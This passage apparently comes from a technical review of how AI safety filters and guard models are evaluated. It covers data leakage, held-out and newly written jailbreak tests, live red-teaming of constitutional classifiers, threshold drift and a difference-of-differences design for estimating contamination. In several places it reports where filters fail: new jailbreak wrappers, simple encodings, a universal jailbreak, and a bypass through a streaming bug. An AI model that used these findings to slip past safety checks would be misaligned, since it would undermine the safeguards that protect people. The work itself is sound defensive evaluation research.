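Most developers train on more than two datasets, which makes any one shortcut less useful. If the harmless data and the attacks both include emails, questions and instructions, sentence form no longer reveals the label. The next table compares probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, none of which were trained on the dataset they are tested on.

| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
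|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| The other 16 datasets in the pool (Fomin) | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

The probe trained on 16 datasets did better on all three. On AdvBench, though, the estimate of about 46% with HarmBench also withheld is close to the best result from training on two datasets. The clearest gain is fewer false alarms on Dolly. The HarmBench results are only roughly comparable, because Wang and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a set of 200 requests, while Fomin used 400.

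In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) respond to both lines of criticism with LODO tests on 13 datasets. With the prompt unchanged, probes had an average AUC of 0.90 on Llama, 0.94 on Qwen and 0.92 on Gemma over the nine datasets that contain attacks. They then added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the activations there. AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well.

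David and Fomin argue that trigger words don't explain the gain, because "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary. This rules out trigger words in the added instruction, but the probe could still be responding to trigger words in the user's message. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

In another test, more relevant to dataset identity, they averaged the difference between attacks and harmless prompts across all the attack sources except one, then used that single direction to detect attacks from the missing source. The AUC was 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen. A marker found in only one dataset couldn't produce that result, so the sources must have something in common, whether harm or a style of writing. On Gemma the AUC was only 0.74 until they added an instruction, which raised it to about 0.93.

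Despite these AUCs, the Llama probe still missed many attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught an average of 31% of attacks without the added instruction and 51% with it. For attacks from Deepset's collection, the rates were 6% and 31%.

Detectors trained on more varied data also did better on Schwarz's matched pairs. Schwarz fitted detectors on three of the language models to about 3,000 requests from a collection with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none taken from the pairs. Their AUC on the 70 main pairs was 0.94–0.97. With thresholds set on the same collection, they caught 87–97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13–26% of the harmless partners, far fewer than the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did. Schwarz changed the fitting method as well as the data, so the improvement can't be credited to variety alone. On three further sets of pairs, the detectors flagged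 only 5–14% of the harmless requests, but their detection rates ranged from 56% to 91%.

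## Tests on newly written attacks

Even when a test dataset is held out, a filter or the language model it was built on may have seen the prompts elsewhere. Attacks that are written or first published after the filter's training, and aren't derived from public datasets, avoid this problem. But they can also differ from older attacks in difficulty, style and labelling, so a low score on them needs as much scrutiny as a high score on a public benchmark.

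### Building a fresh test

The attacks need new authors, and a language model can write them, but its text may favour filters related to that model. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) discovered this by accident in *BELLS-O*. Their benchmark covers 33 systems, both specialised filters and general language models asked to judge whether a prompt is harmful. Its 1,100 harmful requests include 300 that the team wrote by hand, 420 from public datasets and 380 that a version of a Mistral model generated. In the first run, Mistral's small Ministral 3B had the highest detection rate by a wide margin, at about 97%. After another model reworded the generated prompts, Ministral's rate fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much. Since only the 380 generated prompts had changed, Ministral's detection rate on those must have fallen by about 9 points.

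The attacks should also date from after the filter's training, which an evaluator can check only if the developer discloses when the training data ends. Even recent attacks can reuse old techniques. Waibl and colleagues made their 6,406 jailbreak prompts by applying 13 known techniques to their own requests, so the set tests filters on new examples of old techniques. They also used an outside tool to turn ten harmful requests into 8,233 attacks. They estimate that these are equivalent to only about 155 independent attacks because the results cluster so strongly.

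Labelling should be blind: annotators shouldn't know which prompts the writer intended as attacks or how any filter scored them. None of the studies in this section describes a fully blind procedure. In BELLS-O, two authors approved every harmful request. Young used expert annotators for 145 new prompts and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Because 135 of the prompts are labelled harmful, that kappa corresponds to about two disagreements. This suggests the labelling was consistent, but annotators can agree and still use a broader definition of harm than a filter's policy does.

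Each attack also needs a harmless counterpart. Kang and colleagues had language models write examples that break a specific rule in a published policy, then write compliant examples on the same topic. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the same jailbreak wrappers as the harmful ones. A filter called LLM Guard caught all 620 attacks that used one of the techniques, but it also flagged all 100 harmless prompts in the same form.

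Once developers can train on a test, its attacks can no longer be assumed to be new to a filter. The BELLS-O datasets are available on request, so anyone who uses them on a later filter has to check that filter's training data or write new prompts. Keeping the prompts private keeps a test useful for longer, but outsiders can't check the labels. Publishing a sample and withholding the rest is a reasonable compromise.

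### Young's 145 new prompts

Young compared ten guard models' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with their accuracy on the 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, the largest drop. But accuracy depends on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts, and 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones.

Young's totals allow separate estimates of the detection rates after one correction. The paper's breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, because the harmless prompts it lists add up to 610 but it gives their total as 510. The correct number must be 510, because it matches the 48.4% overall accuracy that Young reports for Llama Guard 3 8B, while 610 would give 51.6%. That leaves 800 attacks and 500 harmless prompts in the public set.

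Qwen3Guard caught 767 of all 935 attacks, or 82.0%, and judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If those 49 include all ten of the new harmless prompts, it caught 39 of the 135 new attacks, or 29%. The other 728 attacks it caught would then be among the 800 public ones, or 91%. The table applies the same calculation to the nine models for which Young gives separate results. The drops in detection rate from public to new attacks were calculated before rounding.

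| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Detection, public | Detection, new | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 29% | 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 37% | 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 22% | 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 43% | 40 |
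| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% | 24% | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 47% | 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 51% | 46% | 5 |

Most of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point fall disappears. It missed nearly four in five attacks in both sets, and its accuracy fell because the new set had few harmless prompts for it to get right. Qwen3Guard's fall gets slightly larger. It would still be more than 50 points if the model had wrongly flagged all ten new harmless prompts, so the assumption about those prompts doesn't affect the main result. With only 135 new attacks, the small falls for Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B could be due to chance.

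A small gap can simply mean that a filter was mediocre to begin with. Young suggests that the models with the smallest gaps, such as Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, may be better choices where operators expect novel attacks, but the detection rates don't support this. That model caught 46% of the new attacks and wrongly flagged 34% of all harmless prompts. The newer Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught 43% of the new attacks, a difference well within chance, but flagged only 12% of harmless prompts and caught far more of the public attacks.

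The cause of the large falls is harder to establish. Young writes that it can't be proven that the models were trained on the public prompts, and that the new prompts may just be a different kind of text. Young also wrote the new prompts, and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. The new prompts are less explicit than most benchmark requests, which probably makes them harder for any filter. Difficulty varies a great deal even among the public attacks. Across all the models, error rates were 9–28% on JailbreakBench's categories and 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet, compared with 77–97% on the five new categories that Young lists.

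Some of the labels are also debatable. The examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund. Young's category counts imply that both are labelled as attacks, but many safety policies would allow them. Some of the filter's "misses" may therefore be correct under its own policy.

### The same filter on more explicit requests

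Qwen3Guard-8B did much better on the new prompts in BELLS-O, so a prompt doesn't get past this filter just by being new. It caught 97.9% of the harmful requests from public datasets and 91.0% of those that Waibl and colleagues wrote by hand, a fall of 7 points instead of 62. They accepted only clearly harmful requests, whereas many of Young's are ambiguous. Scoring may also contribute to the difference, because BELLS-O counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as detections.

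Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on these requests. All of them did worse on the hand-written ones, though one did so by only 0.1 points.

| System | Type | Public requests caught | Hand-written requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | 97.9% | 91.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 98.6% | 84.8% |
| WildGuard | Specialised | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 80.6% | 52.0% |
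| gpt-oss-120b | General | 98.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 93.5% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 79.0% | 56.7% |

The general models are a useful comparison because their developers didn't build them as safety filters. If the specialised filters did well on public requests mainly because they had trained on them, their scores should fall much more than the general models' scores on the hand-written requests. The median fall was about 12 points for the specialised filters and 9 for the general models, which gives little reason to think that specialised training is the main cause. Most of the fall seems to come from the hand-written requests being harder, but the general models may also have seen the public datasets, so this comparison can't rule out leakage.

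### General models against specialised filters

The idea of using general models as a baseline comes from an earlier benchmark, BELLS. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) sorted prompts by how harmful they are and by whether they use a jailbreak. They collected 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful direct requests, then made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They compared five specialised products with six general models that had only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

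The paper's main results table appears to have the headings for direct requests and jailbreaks swapped, judging by the paper's separate results for each type of harm. The figures below correct for this.

| System | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless direct requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
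| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

All six general models ranked above all five products on the benchmark's combined score. Half of that score comes from avoiding false positives on harmless direct requests, and a quarter from each of the two detection rates. The best product, Nvidia's NeMo, also used a general model, GPT-3.5, with a long prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting varied misuse requires general ability. They called this the "bitter lesson", after the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

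One objection is that Prompt Guard and LLM Guard are built to detect jailbreaks or injections, so they should pass direct requests. On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard beat DeepSeek V3 by 19 points. In a blog post about the paper, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team replies that a deployed filter has to handle the full range of threats. That is a fair reason not to rely on LLM Guard alone, but it doesn't show that the filter is bad at its intended task. A stronger criticism is that it missed every attack in some simple encodings. The post also reports that specialised filters flagged harmless questions placed in jailbreak templates, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The combined score doesn't count these false positives.

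A commenter objected that the harmless prompts were too easy, so they couldn't show whether general models are overcautious. The commenter also objected that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the cost of running it. The team suggested using a smaller model as the monitor, which they guessed would add about 10% but hadn't tested.

Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may favour GPT-4, which did the initial labelling before people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because models from other companies also beat the products.

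BELLS is only partly new, which is a bigger limitation when the concern is leakage. Its direct requests come largely from public datasets, and about 85% of its harmful jailbreaks use story or role-play templates, mostly from public collections. The team withholds the full dataset to prevent gaming, but developers could already have trained on much of its source material.

BELLS-O is a better test and uses newer systems. The next table compares detection rates for public jailbreaks collected by Shen and colleagues with those for new jailbreaks made by Waibl and colleagues. The last column covers harmless requests in the same wrappers as the new attacks. Prompt Guard 2's rate on new attacks is calculated from its results for each technique.

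| System | Type | Public jailbreaks caught | New jailbreaks caught | Harmless wrapped requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Specialised | 93.1% | 18% | 12.9% |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 91.8% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 72.0% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 97.5% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 84.2% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 83.6% | 83.4% | 7.4% |
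| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 68.1% | 75.8% | 16.9% |

The three general models did about as well or better on the new jailbreaks, so these aren't harder for every system. The specialised filters, however, lost between 12 and 75 points. PIGuard and LLM Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, so on this set they were detecting the jailbreak wrapper rather than the harm in the request.

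This is good evidence that high scores on well-known jailbreaks don't carry over to other techniques, but it doesn't prove that the filters were trained on the public collection. Prompt Guard 2 checks only for explicit attempts to override instructions, which many of the new attacks don't contain. The labelling rule also matters. One reader of the BELLS post argued that flagging harmless jailbreaks does little harm because ordinary users don't write them. The team replied that fiction writers and others do use convoluted prompts. Anyone who agrees with the reader can ignore the last column, but Prompt Guard 2 still missed more than four in five of the new attacks.

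Waibl and colleagues revise the "bitter lesson" in light of their results. On direct requests, Qwen3Guard matched the best general models, and the specialised filters were typically about five times faster. General models did better on jailbreaks. On prompt injection, PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a 0.3% false-positive rate, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the injection datasets were public and the general models had been asked about harm, not injection, so that comparison is weak evidence of how well either kind of model would catch newly written injections.

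### Live red-teaming

In live red-teaming, people attack a running system, see what gets through and try again. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, for filters it calls constitutional classifiers. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

In the first study in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by a prototype filter. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets answers to nearly all of a set of prohibited questions. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because a software error, which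 a test of the filter alone would not have found, kept sending text after the filter had flagged it.

Finding no successes doesn't rule out rare ones. If all 405 people had made serious, independent attempts, the true success rate per person could still be as high as about 0.7%, or around 70 successes among 10,000 similar attackers. The prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests for practical use. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and helped the system refuse over 95% of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% without the filters. Because that jailbreak test was automated, the study didn't show that the same system could both withstand live attackers and keep refusals low.

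*Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closer. Anthropic asked red-teamers to get answers to eight prohibited questions and counted an attack as high-risk if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table covers three designs that preceded the final one.

| Filter design | High-risk attacks found | Queries by red-teamers | Attacks per 100,000 queries |
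|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and responses | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads the response together with the prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate filters were universal at the half-detail standard. The same kind of design, with different models, had survived the first study, so a system's resistance in one round of testing may not last. The improvement in the second row is less certain than it looks, because the second design received far fewer queries. Even if the first two designs were equally secure, there would be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of their 15 high-risk attacks in the second.

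The final design adds a probe and had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks among the four designs. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic ran the filter on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of exchanges. These results are much stronger evidence of robustness than a high score on a public benchmark, because the attackers could adapt and the filter was still usable.

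The bounty programme doesn't represent every attacker. No participant found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the design that runs a lightweight check before a stronger one, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's results also cover only weapons-related questions and count successful attacks on the whole system, so they can't be compared directly with the detection rates in BELLS-O or Young's study.

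## When a fall in score does not show leakage

A filter may score lower on new data because it was trained on the old data, but the fall can have at least six other causes. Several can act at once, and each needs its own check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Harder items | See whether filters that can't have trained on the old items also do worse on the new ones |
| Disputed labels | Have people relabel the missed items without seeing any filter's verdict |
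| A different definition of harm | Compare the test's labels with the task the developer built the filter for |
| A threshold that no longer fits | Compare AUC, or detection rates at the same false-positive rate |
| The wrong input format | Use the developer's documented format and count unreadable answers |
| Chance | Calculate a confidence interval for the fall |

### A perfect score and a zero

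*GuardNet* reports a fall in score that looks like memorisation but reflects a change of task. The paper presents an ensemble of small neural networks that detects injections and jailbreaks, and compares it with other filters, including ProtectAI v2. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model generated for the project, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The paper treats this fall as evidence of memorisation and of a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

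Chance can't explain the zero, because a filter that misses all 100 harmful requests almost certainly has a true detection rate below about 4% on requests like these. But the two tests contain different kinds of attack. The 50-prompt set has injections and jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench's harmful requests are plain ones, such as "Write a keylogger script", with no text meant to override instructions.

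Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the detector is for prompt injections in English and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The company's announcement of the detector, *NEW to LLM Guard*, says it removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it wanted a separate model to handle them. Plain harmful requests are even further from the detector's task, so passing all 100 was correct under the detector's definition of an attack.

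Fomin's results fit this explanation. ProtectAI v2 caught every password-extraction attack and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the plainly harmful requests. Those requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench is older than this version of the detector, so the detector fails on old harmful requests as well as new ones. Some of JailbreakBench's requests also come from AdvBench, so they predate the detector too.

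The perfect result on extraction attacks is less reliable than the zero on harmful requests. Fomin attached a system prompt to every extraction attack, and the detector's input included it. Protect AI advises against using the detector on system prompts because it produces false positives on them, so the system prompt may have triggered some of the detections. These datasets have no harmless prompts that could be used to check this.

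ProtectAI v2 may still have memorised some of the 50 prompts it classified perfectly. The GuardNet team says that set overlaps with public data. A perfect score on 50 prompts is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 93%. Testing for memorisation would require new injections, because the detector would miss plain harmful requests whether or not it had memorised any of the 50.

Protect AI's own results cover the right task. Accuracy was 99.93% on its evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. The detection rate barely changed, from 99.94% to 99.74%. Almost all of the fall in accuracy came from false alarms, which occurred on about 9% of the harmless prompts among the 20,000. This is some evidence that detection carries over to other injections, but the company doesn't describe checking those datasets for near-duplicates of its training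 data.

The GuardNet comparison also has a scoring problem. The paper says it ranks filters on JailbreakBench by their highest F1 at any threshold. Flagging all 200 requests would give a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667, so no filter with an adjustable threshold should have a highest F1 below that. ProtectAI v2's 0.000 must therefore come from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's 0.714 comes from the threshold that scored best on the test itself. At that threshold, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. AUC is a fairer comparison and still favours GuardNet, but by a smaller margin, 0.747 to 0.600.

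### A threshold that no longer fits

Changing the threshold can move F1 almost as much as changing the test. On the 50-prompt set, raising GuardNet's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, a difference of 0.15 with the same filter and prompts. The team reports a "generalization gap" of about 0.21 between the 0.92 and GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 on JailbreakBench.

The choice of threshold can't be the only cause of GuardNet's fall, because AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747. The change in the type of attack is a plausible reason. An earlier version of GuardNet had an F1 of only about 0.65 on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful content in its training pool, compared with about 0.95 on its other data sources. The filter was therefore weak on harmful content even from a source it had trained on.

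*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) isolates the effect of the threshold by keeping the prompts the same. Shire and Kim trained probes on language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across the 18 comparisons, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, but AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

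The prompts were identical, so neither leakage nor harder items can explain those changes. The update shifted the scores but did not change their order much. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase. If accuracy falls while AUC holds steady, an evaluator should therefore check the threshold before suspecting leakage.

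Comparing filters at different false-positive rates can also reverse their ranking. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2, but it flagged far more harmless prompts. When its threshold was raised to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks.

### Formats, labels and difficulty

Guard models can be sensitive to the instructions around the text they classify. Young ran five guard models with seven different prompt templates on the same 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Young's program could not extract a verdict from 13–21% of the answers given by Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B. A scoring program that counts such answers as "safe" will report missed attacks on prompts that the model never labeled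 safe.

The effect can be even larger when a general model acts as the filter. Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts and found that it caught 11% of indirect injections with a basic instruction and 93% when told to act as a security analyst. The false-positive rate also rose, from 1.4% to 18.9%, so the new instruction had partly the same effect as lowering the threshold.

A poor format may lower the scores on old and new items equally, so it doesn't necessarily create a gap between them. It could explain a gap without leakage if the evaluator changes the format between tests, or if the new items are longer or have a structure that the filter can't represent.

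An evaluator can detect hard or mislabelled prompts by checking how many filters miss them. If nearly every filter gets a prompt wrong, the prompt is probably hard or its label is questionable. If only one does, the problem is more likely to be that filter. At least seven of Young's ten guard models failed on the same 291 prompts. Only 145 prompts in the study were new, so at least half of the 291 were public. Public prompts can therefore be hard too, and a filter's score on them depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picks.

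Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical version of this comparison on chat models' refusals. They analysed 61 model configurations in ten languages, using a model in which the chance of a safe response depends on:

- how robust the chat model is overall
- how hard the prompt is in English
- how much harder the language makes prompts in general
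- any remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language

Some prompts with a large remaining difficulty were badly mistranslated. The same method could find faulty items in filter tests, given verdicts from enough filters. It could not identify leakage by itself, because a filter can do unexpectedly well on an item for other reasons.

### A test that separates the causes

The most direct test for leakage is to rewrite the test items and see whether the filter does worse on them. But rewriting alone can make items harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared language models' accuracy on original and reworded benchmark questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, even models used as clean references scored about 21 points lower on the reworded versions.

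Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the clean model's gap. Across four benchmarks, models deliberately trained on the test questions still had an average gap of 18.7 points. Two models trained only on the benchmarks' official training data had an average gap of −1.2 points, or practically none.

A similar test for safety filters would have five steps:

1. **Choose a control filter.** It should do the same job as the filter under suspicion but have had no chance to train on the old items. The language model underneath it must not have seen them either. A developer can retrain the filter without those items, while an outside evaluator may have to use a filter that predates them.
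2. **Rewrite a random sample of old items.** The sample should include attacks and harmless prompts, with the same mix of classes and attack types in both versions. People who don't know the filters' verdicts should check that each rewrite deserves the same label. Choosing only attacks that the suspect filter caught would create a fall even without leakage, because its detection rate on those originals is 100% by construction.
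3. **Match the difficulty.** *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models, using the share of an older panel of models that answers each question correctly. An evaluator could do the same with a panel of older filters and redo any rewrite that the panel finds much easier or harder than the original.
4. **Fix the false-positive rate.** Each filter should run in its documented format, with thresholds that flag the same share of harmless prompts in the old and rewritten sets.
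5. **Compare the falls in detection.** The control filter's fall estimates how much harder the rewrites are. Any additional fall for the suspect filter is the estimate of leakage.

As a formula, with *S* for the suspect filter's detection rate and *C* for the control's:

leakage estimate = (*S*_old − *S*_rewritten) − (*C*_old − *C*_rewritten)

This is called a difference of differences. Suppose an evaluator rewrites 400 old attacks and gets these detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate:

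| | Old attacks | Rewritten attacks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect filter | 92% | 70% | 22 |
| Control filter | 80% | 68% | 12 |

The leakage estimate is 22 − 12, or 10 points. Without the control, the evaluator would have attributed all 22 points to leakage.

To find the margin of error, the evaluator applies the same formula to each attack and its rewrite, counting a detection as 1 and a miss as 0. If the suspect filter catches only the original and the control catches both, the result is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1), or 1. The average over the 400 pairs is 0.10. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is

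0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.8 / √400 = 0.10 ± 0.078

or about 2 to 18 points. That is evidence of leakage, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With 100 pairs, the interval would run from about −6 to 26 points, so the same 10-point estimate could be due to chance. Shared templates would widen the interval further, as would choosing thresholds from a small number of harmless prompts.

The method assumes that both filters' scores would have fallen by the same amount without leakage. This is unlikely if their starting scores are far apart. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about 22% of Young's public attacks, so its score could not have fallen by 40 points however hard the new attacks were. The control should therefore have a starting score similar to that of the filter being tested, where possible.

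Repeating the calculation with odds (detections divided by misses) is a useful check. In the example, the suspect filter's odds of detecting an attack fall by a factor of 4.9 and the control's by a factor of 1.9, so both calculations point to leakage.

### What rewrites can miss

A filter that trained on an attack may also get better at detecting paraphrases of it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this effect in four small language models by adding 100 questions from GSM8K, a maths benchmark, to their training data. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore have detected only 6 of the 25 points, missing an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

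Safety filters do a different job, so that share may not apply to them. But the result means that a leakage estimate based on paraphrases is probably too low, and an estimate near zero doesn't rule leakage out. Adding completely new requests of the same type helps. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination in language models, uses both reworded and newly generated questions. When Xiao and Cheng reanalysed its data, comparing originals with paraphrases missed the models that had trained on the paraphrased test, but there was a gap of 33 points between the paraphrases and the newly generated questions.

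The test also needs many questions. In Opoku and Banahene's simulations, an audit of 200 questions detected a ten-point advantage for the original wording at least 95% of the time. With 100 questions, their more cautious method for small samples almost never detected even a 20-point advantage. A stricter rule, which used a separate set of private questions to allow for the effect of rewriting, detected a ten-point advantage in only 5–11% of audits with 200 benchmark questions. JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests are therefore probably too few for this kind of test.

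No published study appears to have applied the full design to safety filters. In the BELLS-O comparison in the previous section, the general models serve as a rough control. The median fall was roughly 3 points larger for the specialised filters than for the general models. But the hand-written requests were not matched to the public ones, so this difference is not a reliable estimate of leakage.

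The closest study to use matched rewrites is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested six guard models on paraphrases of chatbot responses. Among responses that a model had confidently rated unsafe, 36–75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Among those it had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that changed the verdict. These percentages overstate how often a single rewrite changes the verdict, because each response had several paraphrases and one change was enough to count.

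Pinneri and Louizos attribute the changes to the models' sensitivity to wording. They did not test for leakage or include a filter known not to have seen the original responses, so their results can't show whether memorisation contributed.
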